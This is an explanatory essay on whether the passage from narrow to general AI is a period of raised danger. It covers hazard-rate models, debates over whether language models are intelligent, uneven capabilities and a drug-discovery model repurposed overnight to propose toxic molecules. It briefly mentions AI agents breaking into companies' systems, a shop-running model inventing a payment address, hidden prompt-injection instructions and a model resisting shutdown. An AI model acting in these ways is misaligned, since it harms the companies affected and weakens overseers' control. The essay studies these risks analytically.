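# Is the passage from narrow to general AI a dangerous period?

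## What narrow AI, general AI and a hazardous period are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. Narrow systems do a single job, such as predicting the shape into which a protein folds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at all or nearly all mental work. Over the past decade, developers have moved from narrow systems towards AGI, and some researchers expect the years of transition to be more dangerous than the years before or after. Others expect no such peak, or expect the danger to rise and then level off.

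*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI-safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of a company that supplies AI training data, is a fair example of the worried view. They fear that states will sabotage or attack one another's AI projects rather than lose a race, that AI will give terrorists the help of an expert virologist or hacker on demand, and that an AI system will slip out of human control. A reader can accept all of this and still deny that there is a special period of danger, because the danger might never go away.

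Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, found that forecasters often mean different things by AGI. It also found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Agreeing on definitions will therefore not end the disagreement, but without agreed definitions nobody can tell how much of it is about more than wording.

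### Narrow, general-purpose, general

A narrow AI system does one task or a few similar ones. A textbook example is a program that predicts a protein's folded shape from its chain of building blocks and can do nothing else.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts worked on, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks and do not specialise in one function or domain. It lists GPT-5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, as an example. The same model drafts letters, writes computer code and answers questions about chemistry.

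AGI requires a high level of ability as well as breadth. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. These include analysing data, writing and solving problems, but not physical work. An imagined example is a single system that a hospital, a law firm and a physics department could each use instead of hiring a new colleague, and that would do each job as well as the colleague would.

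Sarma and colleagues set a slightly different bar for general AI, which is the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. A system could clear that bar and still fail at mental work that nobody pays for. The choice of end point can change the length of the passage from narrow to general AI by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116, 69 years later. The gap arises because the second forecast is about when employers will have handed all work over to machines, not just when machines could do it. Forecasts have moved much closer since then.

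Today's leading models are general-purpose, but they do not match people at everything. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed what most experts agreed such models could and could not do. The models could solve graduate-level mathematics exam problems, for example, but could not do housework with a robot body or work as well in poorly documented languages as in English. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Some of the listed limits are already out of date, notably the one on mathematics that needs new ideas. The models' abilities are still uneven, which researchers call jaggedness.

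"Narrow" and "general" name the ends of a range, and even the textbook example of narrow AI, protein folding, is hard to place on it. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3, a successor to the best-known protein-folding program, in the same table of general-purpose systems as GPT-5. They do so because scientists can adapt a model of this type to other jobs, such as predicting where a small molecule will bind or designing new peptides (short chains of the building blocks that make up proteins). This arguably stretches the term, but it shows why it is hard to pick a year when AI stopped being narrow and date the start of a dangerous period from it.

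### Measuring danger

The usual measure of how dangerous a period is compared with others is the hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Actuaries use the same measure for human deaths. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply it to civilisation as a whole in *Existential Risk and Growth*, where a catastrophe means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

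Write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t, and S(t) for the chance of having got that far without a catastrophe. At the start S is 1. In each short stretch of time dt, S shrinks by h(t) × S(t) × dt, because only a world that has survived so far can still meet its catastrophe. Adding up all the short stretches gives the chance of getting through a period of length T:

S(T) = exp(−∫h(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to T.

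The integral is the area under the hazard curve, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call cumulative risk. It is the only feature of the curve that affects the chance of surviving the period.

Suppose the hazard rate is 3% a year for ten years. The area under the hazard curve is 0.30, so the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−0.30), or about 74%, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 26%. A rate of 10% a year for three years gives the same result, as does 0.1% a year for 300 years. (These are continuous rates. If 3% and 10% were the chances for each whole year, the totals would be 26.3% and 27.1%.) A short period of high risk can therefore be as dangerous as a long period of low risk, so we can't infer much from how bad the peak will be without knowing how long it will last.

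A hazard rate is always the rate of a particular catastrophe. The hazard rate for an AI system breaking into a company's computers may climb steeply while the rate for human extinction barely changes, so two people arguing about "the danger" may have different rates in mind. Nor can anyone work out the hazard rate for extinction from past events alone. For natural causes, there is at least a long history to draw on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on that history and the survival of other mammals, that the natural extinction rate is below one in 870,000 a year. AI has no such history, so people have to argue from small incidents, laboratory experiments, theory and analogy, all of which require further assumptions to say anything about extinction risk.

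### Four shapes

A hazardous period is a stretch of time in which the hazard rate is clearly higher than both before and after. Whether the passage to AGI is one depends on how the rate changes over time. Four patterns cover most of what people expect. To compare them, this section uses invented numbers, starting with a rate of 0.1% a year today.

- **Flat.** AI brings its share of accidents and crimes, as other technologies do, but the rate of catastrophe stays at about 0.1%.
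- **Hump.** The rate climbs to 3%, stays there for ten years and returns to 0.1%. The decade carries a 26% chance of catastrophe.
- **Plateau.** The rate climbs to 3% and stays. The chance of having escaped falls below one half after about 23 years, and to 5% after a century.
- **Spike.** The rate hardly moves until one event, say the first release of a system abler than its makers, and a 26% chance of catastrophe falls within the few weeks around it. Afterwards the rate is low again.

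Only the hump and the spike are periods that end. Someone who expects the plateau should not speak of a transition, or at least not of a dangerous one, because the danger lies in the lasting state that follows.

The hump and the plateau look the same while the rate is rising. In the fifth year at 3%, even a perfect measurement of the present couldn't show which curve the world is on. The difference is whether there is some reason for the rate to come down. Writers on nuclear weapons and other man-made threats call a passing danger a "time of perils", and the case for one therefore needs an argument about the future as well as evidence of present risk.

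Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. Any fixed rate fails that test, including the 0.1% a year after the hump. A thousand years at that rate leave a 37% chance of survival, and the chance keeps shrinking. A rate that falls towards zero can also fail if it falls too slowly. The area is infinite if the rate falls in proportion to 1/t, but finite if it falls in proportion to 1/t². A fall from 3% to 0.1% would be excellent news for most practical purposes, but it would not make civilisation safe.

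### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk, from *Superintelligence* (2014), best explains why humps and spikes call for different behaviour. State risk comes from being in a certain situation, and it builds up for as long as the situation lasts. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids: if nobody learns to deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from making a transition. It arises only when the transition begins, and the total does not in general depend on how long the transition takes.

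State risk sets the height of the curve, so each year of delay adds to the area under it. This gives people a continuing reason to leave a dangerous state quickly. With step risk, the area is the same however wide or narrow the spike is, so waiting does neither harm nor good in itself, and helps only if people use the time to prepare.

Most real choices mix the two. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, worked out the trade-off for a superintelligent system, meaning one far abler than people. Suppose that humanity faces a background hazard of h a year until somebody launches the system, that a successful launch ends the background hazard, that the launch goes fatally wrong with probability r, and that safety research cuts r by a proportion λ each year. Waiting costs h(1 − r) a year, because a catastrophe may strike first and ruin a launch that would have gone well. It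 gains λr a year, from the extra safety. The two are equal when

r = h/(h + λ).

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and safety improving by 10% a year, r comes to about 1%. Under the model, it is better to wait while the launch is riskier than that and to go ahead once it is safer. Binder noticed that a government fearing for its own survival will put the danger to itself in the formula instead of the danger to humanity. If it estimates that danger at 1% a year, it will accept a launch with a 9% chance of disaster. The model also assumes that a successful launch protects everyone, which is a strong assumption when there are several rival developers.

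Moving faster through a dangerous period lowers the total risk if the danger comes from being in that state. If the danger comes from developing new technology, the effect depends on how sharply the hazard rises with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time taken, so the total changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Speeding up therefore lowers the total when ζ is below 1, raises it when ζ is above 1, and makes no difference when ζ is exactly 1, as with a pure step risk. This result assumes no policy response. When a planner can also spend on safety, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed helps over a wider range of ζ, at least in the model they studied. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological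 growth that minimises risk is typically positive, and object that much of the earlier literature treated stagnation as perfectly safe. Their argument concerns technology as a whole, so it does not follow that speeding up AI alone would lower the risk.

Bostrom's comparisons of state risk and step risk show how much the result depends on what one counts as a catastrophe. In his 2014 book, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, he judged the state risks of remaining without advanced AI to be low beside the step risk of building it, and so regarded fast progress in computer hardware as broadly undesirable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people now alive and counts their ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day, as part of the harm of waiting, which makes the present state itself deadly. If people have 40 years left on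 average, and superintelligent medicine would give them 1,400, then launching at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everybody satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means any x below about 97%. The paper explicitly leaves future generations for other work, though they were the reason extinction looked so much worse than ordinary mortality. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and so has a personal stake in the calculation, calls the acceleration that Bostrom defends abhorrent.

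For many settings of Bostrom's model, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then delay its full deployment for some months or a few years, because researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing from its predecessors. In the same paper, he warns that before anyone deploys AGI, specialised systems might spread the ability to make biological weapons, make possible vast swarms of autonomous drones, or raise the stakes between states enough to set off a major war. If he is right, the danger rises in the years between narrow and general AI and then spikes when AGI arrives. Hurrying through the first danger would conflict with preparing for the second.

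### What to ask of a case

We can tell which shape a danger has by asking what causes it, when it begins, and what would end it. The answers differ considerably across the dangers that worry Hendrycks and colleagues.

The danger from terrorists comes from easy access to expert skill. A specialised biology model might provide that skill just as well as a general one, so the danger can begin long before AGI. The arrival of AGI would not end it, because once such a model's files are public, nobody can withdraw them. The risk then falls only if defences such as vaccines or the screening of synthetic DNA orders catch up. If they never do, the risk stays at a plateau.

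A race between states begins when one government believes that another is about to pull ahead, whatever the machines can do at the time. It could end with a treaty, one side's victory, or general disappointment with the technology. For the danger from such a race, a rise followed by a fall is at least a natural guess.

Loss of control requires a system that can get its way against people trying to stop it. The risk may spike only once, when AI crosses that threshold, if getting one such system right teaches researchers how to get the rest right. But developers will go on building stronger systems. If each one has to be made safe afresh, the risk will spike repeatedly, and enough spikes add up to the same total risk as a long plateau of steady risk.

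## Language models: intelligent, or quasi-intelligent data systems?

Whether a machine could escape human control seems to depend on what kind of thing it is, and people disagree about that even for the most familiar AI systems, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some philosophers and social scientists think a language model is only quasi-intelligent. In their view, it performs tasks as if it understood them but is really a data system that holds a compressed version of a huge amount of human writing and can produce new writing from it.

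Some people infer from this that language models can't be very dangerous, because nothing in them wants anything. Others infer that they are especially dangerous, because a system that does not understand its work will make mistakes that nobody expects. If only real understanding is dangerous, the danger has hardly begun, but if the lack of understanding is dangerous, the danger should end once machines know what they are doing.

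### Summaries of human writing

In the essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell describes how developers train a language model. A training program gives the model a passage with the last word missing. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the program then adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the right word. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the model should assign a high probability to "deserved" and a very low one to "grapes". Developers repeat this over vast amounts of text. They then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, until it can hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

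*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) compares a language model with a market price. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and people can act on it without learning the details. Government statistics do something similar for a population. These summaries lose most of the information that went into them, but they let strangers coordinate. A language model sums up written culture, and it can also rework what it sums up, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

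An intelligent agent, by contrast, perceives a changing world, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that a machine could do this one day, since human brains do, but they deny that developers will get there by training larger language models on more data. They point to "hallucination", in which a model confidently states something false. They attribute this to the models having no conception of truth, so that they produce true and false sentences by the same process of sampling likely text.

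Farrell and Shalizi, two of the four authors, restated the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They note that a statistical model that performs well on average does so partly by performing worse in rare situations. Language models should therefore be weakest on anything unusual or new, and they may give no sign that a case is beyond their ability. Most of the argument is about how best to describe the models, but this part is a prediction, and events in 2026 tested it.

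The philosopher Luciano Floridi also denies that the models are intelligent, but he is willing to call them agents. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that engineers have separated the ability to act from the need to understand anything. The philosopher van Lier quotes Floridi's phrase for the resulting systems, "intelligence-free agents". In the abstract of a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Floridi describes systems that solve problems and have serious consequences without any understanding or intention. He would ask what kind of agents these systems are instead of whether AI really thinks.

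This disagreement between Floridi and Farrell's group matters more to the question of danger than their agreement does. If a language model is like a library, it does nothing until somebody uses it, so the people to watch are its users. If it is an agent without intelligence, it can send messages, spend money and run programs, so somebody has to watch the system as well.

### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers leaves open whether language models have minds. In a talk at the Simons Foundation, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he described them as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes it. If a model managing a calendar keeps moving meetings away from Friday, its user can say that it quasi-believes Friday is a holiday, and can predict that it will move the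 next meeting too, without deciding whether it really believes this.

The definition is easy to meet. A chess program, for example, quasi-believes that its queen is under attack. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of the conversation and sidesteps the more interesting problem of experience. That is a fair complaint about a theory of minds, but someone who only wants to predict what a system will do next doesn't need to solve that problem.

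Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether talk of beliefs really does help to predict what models do. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three settings. It had to judge whether patients needed a test for chronic kidney disease, work out who was secretly the killer in the party game Werewolf, and forecast the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, sometimes under stated rules, such as a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case, and that the chance of a "yes" decision depended on it as follows:

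logit Pr(yes) = a + b × logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

If a model's answers were unrelated to one another, no single number could predict them. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the strongest models, a version of the formula that Smolin and Wilder fitted in two of the settings also predicted decisions well in the third.

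The test covers only questions with two possible answers, and it can't be used to distinguish beliefs from quasi-beliefs. But it is evidence against the view that language models, at least the best ones, are collections of unconnected responses.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego went much further, arguing in a *Nature* comment that current language models already have general intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made this argument earlier, comparing such models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was very slow by later standards but already general-purpose.

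Chen and colleagues define a generally intelligent system much as Bengio and colleagues do, as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for their university, they require breadth across fields and competence within them, but not perfection, mastery of every subject or a human way of thinking. No human is perfect or masters every subject, yet people credit one another with general intelligence.

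Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. At the lowest, a system can read, write and converse adequately. At the expert tier, it wins olympiad gold medals and solves PhD-level problems in several fields. At the superhuman tier, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans do. In February, they judged that the best models had reached the expert tier. They argued that this is enough to show intelligence, because we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, not by looking inside their heads.

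Philosophers soon attacked that step. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin imagined a look-up table listing a good reply to anything anyone might type. The table would pass every written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. It would also be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin's point is that good answers alone can't prove intelligence, because how they are produced matters too. Eryk Salvaggio, in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), traces the Nature argument to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Alan Turing.

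Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, objects that we can explain a language model's behaviour without intelligence, as statistical prediction of the next word, but have no such rival explanation for a person's behaviour. The objection is weaker than it looks, because training that rewards good predictions explains how a model came about, much as natural selection explains how brains came about, and neither settles what now goes on inside. Bergen says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Even Farrell and Shalizi, who agree with Vannacci about intelligence, admit that the representations inside a model are often obscure.

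Other objections concern the word "general". *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a slide from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Will Conner argued that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked, would count as intelligent. Conner thought this reply much too hasty.

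Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, rely more on evidence. They cite an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was stated in the input. A test that counted only matching ratings would have missed this difference. A confident wrong answer does more harm than an admission of ignorance, so the objection matters for safety whether or not the models are intelligent.

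### What the models did in 2026

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also listed things that models could not do, and part of the list was out of date within the year. When they wrote, models had already solved some open problems in mathematics. The researchers said the models did this by quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. They also thought that models struggled with long chains of reasoning.

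In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The result may therefore owe more to human ideas than it first appeared.

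The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is better evidence of invention. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2^n steps, and according to the hypothesis, no method could avoid exponential growth of this kind. OpenAI's AI found one that does, along with a machine-checked proof, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recorded in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic described its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

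These results refute the claim that models succeed only on neglected problems. They also refute the claim that models can't sustain a long line of reasoning, at least where a computer can check the steps. And they are strong evidence against the prediction that a summary of human writing will fail on anything new. Many papers in the field had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a faithful summary of the literature would have reached the wrong conclusion. Models may still work by recombination, but if so, recombination doesn't limit them much. In mathematics and computer science, models have now reached the superhuman tier that Chen and colleagues left open in February.

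Other results from the same autumn are much less impressive. In October, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI-written change to it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

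The robot result supports both sides. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system trained mainly on language can't handle physical tasks at all. But failing four times in ten is too often for a household robot. So far in 2026, therefore, the claims that models are unreliable in messy, practical work and that they do not match people at everything still stand.

### Why abilities are so uneven

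In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives earlier examples of the same pattern. Models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level questions had trouble saying whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, the model set prices and sold goods, but it also passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, invented a payment address, and sold metal cubes at a loss. Mitchell describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were rather small. Several models then did much worse.

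The word "jaggedness" comes from picturing the limit of what AI can do as a jagged line drawn through tasks that look equally hard to people. Some of these tasks lie well inside the line and others well outside it. Many people expect the line to become smoother as models improve. Toner gives four reasons why it may not.

Her first reason is that some tasks are hard to verify. Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works very well when a computer can do the scoring. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof, which helps explain why models became good at mathematics so quickly. But nobody can score a business strategy until years later, and even arranging a child's summer camps, which takes no great intellect, has no obvious score.

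Second, the context for a task may not be written down. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model because it is already text. But a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants has to use several awkward websites and partly outdated guidance, and must know whom to call for an exception. FrontierCode may show that software has some of this problem too. Maintainers judge a change partly by habits and plans that appear nowhere in the files, so they may not want a change even if it runs perfectly.

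A third difficulty is deliberate attacks. Nobody is trying to trick a scientist's AI research assistant, but a company that opens its AI system to the public has to expect attempts, and an army can be certain of them. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Toner accepts that models are becoming harder to fool, but attackers who put in time and effort still succeed.

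The fourth is physical work. Much of laboratory science is building a part, finding that it doesn't fit and building another. Toner's husband, a chemist, had a takeaway food container taped to one of his instruments. Some desk jobs also have a physical side. An event planner, for example, does better after walking round the venue.

These obstacles probably won't last equally long. Adversaries seem likely to last the longest, because attackers can use better AI too. Physical work may stop being an obstacle sooner than Toner expected, since a simulator can score a robot's attempts automatically, much as a proof checker scores proofs. Some people think all four obstacles will disappear once AI can do AI research and repair its own weaknesses. Toner allows that they may be right, but AI's ability to do research is itself jagged, as OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks show.

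Toner expects a turbulent transition even if AI abilities remain jagged, and thinks the order in which they arrive matters a great deal. If models become good at attacking computers well before they become good at defending them, the danger will rise in between, whatever their other abilities. She therefore wants people to push AI for biological defence, computer security and safety research now, rather than wait for models that are good at everything.

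Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that AI will ever pass through a stage of being roughly human overall. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They argue that any single scale for weighing these against one another would be arbitrary. If they are right, there is no sharp break between narrow and general AI, and there may never be a year in which AGI arrives. That is a problem for the view that the dangerous period ends with AGI, because its end would have no date, and systems that far surpass people in some ways might still have weaknesses in others.

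### "Only quasi-intelligent, so safe"

This inference also assumes that something without understanding can't do great harm. That assumption is false, and Farrell and colleagues provide a good counterexample. Before 2008, central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the trouble building up in the housing market, and a financial crisis followed. The harm didn't require the variables to understand anything.

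Maudlin's look-up table illustrates the same point. If it were connected to a company's network so that its replies were commands, it would do whatever a brilliant hacker would do, and the company would lose just as much.

A more careful version of the inference is that a mind is needed for one particular danger, a system that works against people for ends of its own. But such a system would be hard to stop because it would keep choosing whatever served its goal and finding ways round obstacles, even in situations nobody had trained it for, and quasi-desires are enough for all of that. If a model acts in every respect as if it wanted to avoid being switched off, its operators have the same problem whether or not it really wants anything.

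Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current models lack persistent goals. That is somewhat reassuring while it remains true, but it is a claim about behaviour and could go out of date as quickly as their claims about mathematics did. The critics' case for safety depends entirely on such claims about what models can't do, and the further claim that models don't understand adds nothing to it.

The danger also depends heavily on what people allow a model to do. A model that only answers questions can mislead, but a person still has to act on the answer. The same model can do far more damage, without understanding anything more, if it has a password, a bank account and permission to work overnight. The AI agents that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 had reached the internet because people made a mistake when setting up the agents' tests.

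Mitchell observes that how people label AI affects the rules they want for it. Those who see it as a new tool think of rules like those for medical devices or cars, while those who see it as an agent that may go rogue think of limits on the computing power used for training. But regulators can choose rules without first settling whether language models have minds.

### "Only quasi-intelligent, so erratic and dangerous"

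The people who make this inference have better evidence, because models do fail in odd ways. It still contains two doubtful steps.

A system that doesn't understand need not be erratic. A chess program understands very little, yet it consistently beats every human player. An intelligent system can also make bizarre mistakes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image-recognition programs that mislabel a picture after somebody has changed it in ways too small for people to see. Critics took this as proof that the programs had learned nothing real, but later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Humans fall for optical illusions, which would seem just as strange to a system that isn't fooled by them. Odd mistakes are therefore poor evidence about whether a system understands. Smolin and Wilder also found that behaviour becomes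 more coherent as models improve, at least in the settings they tried.

The other step is from erratic to dangerous. What reaches the world is roughly

uncaught errors = number of tasks × failure rate × share of errors that the checks miss.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 proofs and gets half of them wrong, but a proof checker rejects every bad one. No errors get through. Now suppose a much better model makes a million decisions about insurance claims and gets 1% wrong, and the company's staff catch only one error in ten. Then 9,000 errors get through, so the more accurate model does more harm. Real understanding might well lower the failure rate, but the harm also depends on how many decisions the model makes and what share of its errors are caught, and both of those depend on the people who use it.

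Progress will push these factors in different directions. As models improve, their users hand over more work and may check less of it. If the failure rate halves while the number of tasks grows tenfold, and checking catches the same share of errors, the number of uncaught errors rises fivefold. So the danger from erratic systems may not end when machines become generally intelligent, though it could shrink much sooner if checking improved. A count of errors also doesn't give the hazard rate for catastrophe, since a single mistake by a system that controls weapons could be far worse than nine thousand mistaken insurance decisions.

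## A drug-discovery model turned to poisons: danger without general ability

A system without understanding can do harm by making mistakes or by giving its users exactly what they asked for. The best-known example of the second involves a small company in North Carolina and software designed only to propose new medicines.

### Reversing the penalty

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases, to give a talk on how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company's scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health, and according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they admitted that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them.

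Software of this kind proposes molecules and scores each one higher if it predicts the desired effect in the body and lower if it predicts toxicity. To prepare the talk, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, reversed the second rule so that predicted toxicity raised the score. They left the program running overnight on an ordinary computer that was several years old. It produced about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

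The list included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They didn't narrow the list down, or make or test any of the molecules. In 2022 they published a short account in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, leaving out the details someone would need to copy the work. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons at King's College London, was one of their co-authors.

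### Knowledge in the software, intention in the user

The company's software had no general ability, only a detailed statistical picture of which chemical structures harm living things. The company needed that picture to keep its medicines safe. It had also used the same software to look for treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's among molecules that act on the same target in the body as a nerve agent. Urbina told Scientific American that the overnight run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". It would therefore be hard to remove the dangerous knowledge without losing the medical knowledge.

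The software had no aim of its own to turn against anyone. To warn people, two scientists gave it a harmful aim for one night. So this kind of danger depends on who can use the system and what they want, regardless of whether the system has real desires or only quasi-desires.

Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors therefore suggested that developers check users' credentials and let outsiders use such models only through a controlled online interface, which could limit what a user may ask for. They also wanted a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and better ethical training for science and computing students. These measures work best when one company holds the model, but four years later the field was more open. According to *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026), anyone with a computer and a basic knowledge of coding can now use machine learning in chemistry.

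### Why narrow dangers might come first

The case is the clearest support for an argument in Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*. AI abilities are uneven, and if they stay that way, some system will become superhuman in one dangerous area while still mediocre at everything else. The first society-wide harms should therefore come from such a system, not from AGI. The article's main example is an expert with bad intentions using a model that is very good at biology. It compares such a model to a gun in the hands of a toddler, who can kill somebody without being clever.

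Part of this is true by definition. Let T₁, T₂, … Tₙ be the dates on which AI matches people at each of n mental abilities. If AGI means matching people at all of them, it arrives only with the last:

T(AGI) = max(T₁, T₂, … Tₙ).

No single ability, dangerous or not, can arrive after that date. But the formula doesn't set the length of the gap, which could be a few months. The gap also depends on how much of the work AI has to do. If an attacker needs only a design from AI, the danger can begin as soon as AI is good at designing. If the attacker needs AI to supply every skill, the danger begins only when the last of those skills arrives, which may not be long before AGI.

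Some of Transformer's other examples fit the argument less well. Translators' loss of work and the harm that flattering chatbots may have done to vulnerable users come from general-purpose models. These cases show that AI short of AGI can do damage, but not that narrow AI can. Transformer also makes an exception for loss of control, which it believes depends on AGI.

### Making is harder than designing

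Nobody knows how many of the 40,000 molecules would really have been poisonous. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), the study showed how easily people can redirect a drug-design model and how much it then produces, but not that any particular new molecule is toxic. The predictions for the new molecules are also the least trustworthy, since statistical models tend to do worst on unfamiliar cases.

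Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. Somebody has to make the substance, keep it stable and use it without being caught or killed. She thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it makes weapons easier to develop.

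An example with invented numbers shows why this objection has force. Suppose an attacker without AI has an 80% chance of finding a sufficiently deadly substance, since such substances are already known, and a 5% chance of managing everything else. The attack then has a 4% chance of success. Perfect design software would raise that only to 5%, because the other steps are the bottleneck. Doubling the chance of completing those steps would raise it to 8%.

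Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, replied that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of weapons. A new agent might also be worse than the old ones, for example because no treatment exists. That would not change the chance of a successful attack, but it would raise the number of deaths.

Ekins and Urbina were also experts who had the software, knew how to change it and could tell what the results meant. Their study is therefore good evidence about what a hostile chemist could do, but weak evidence about what an amateur could do. They worried about the later steps too, and warned that the companies that make chemicals to order were poorly regulated.

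### Biological design tools

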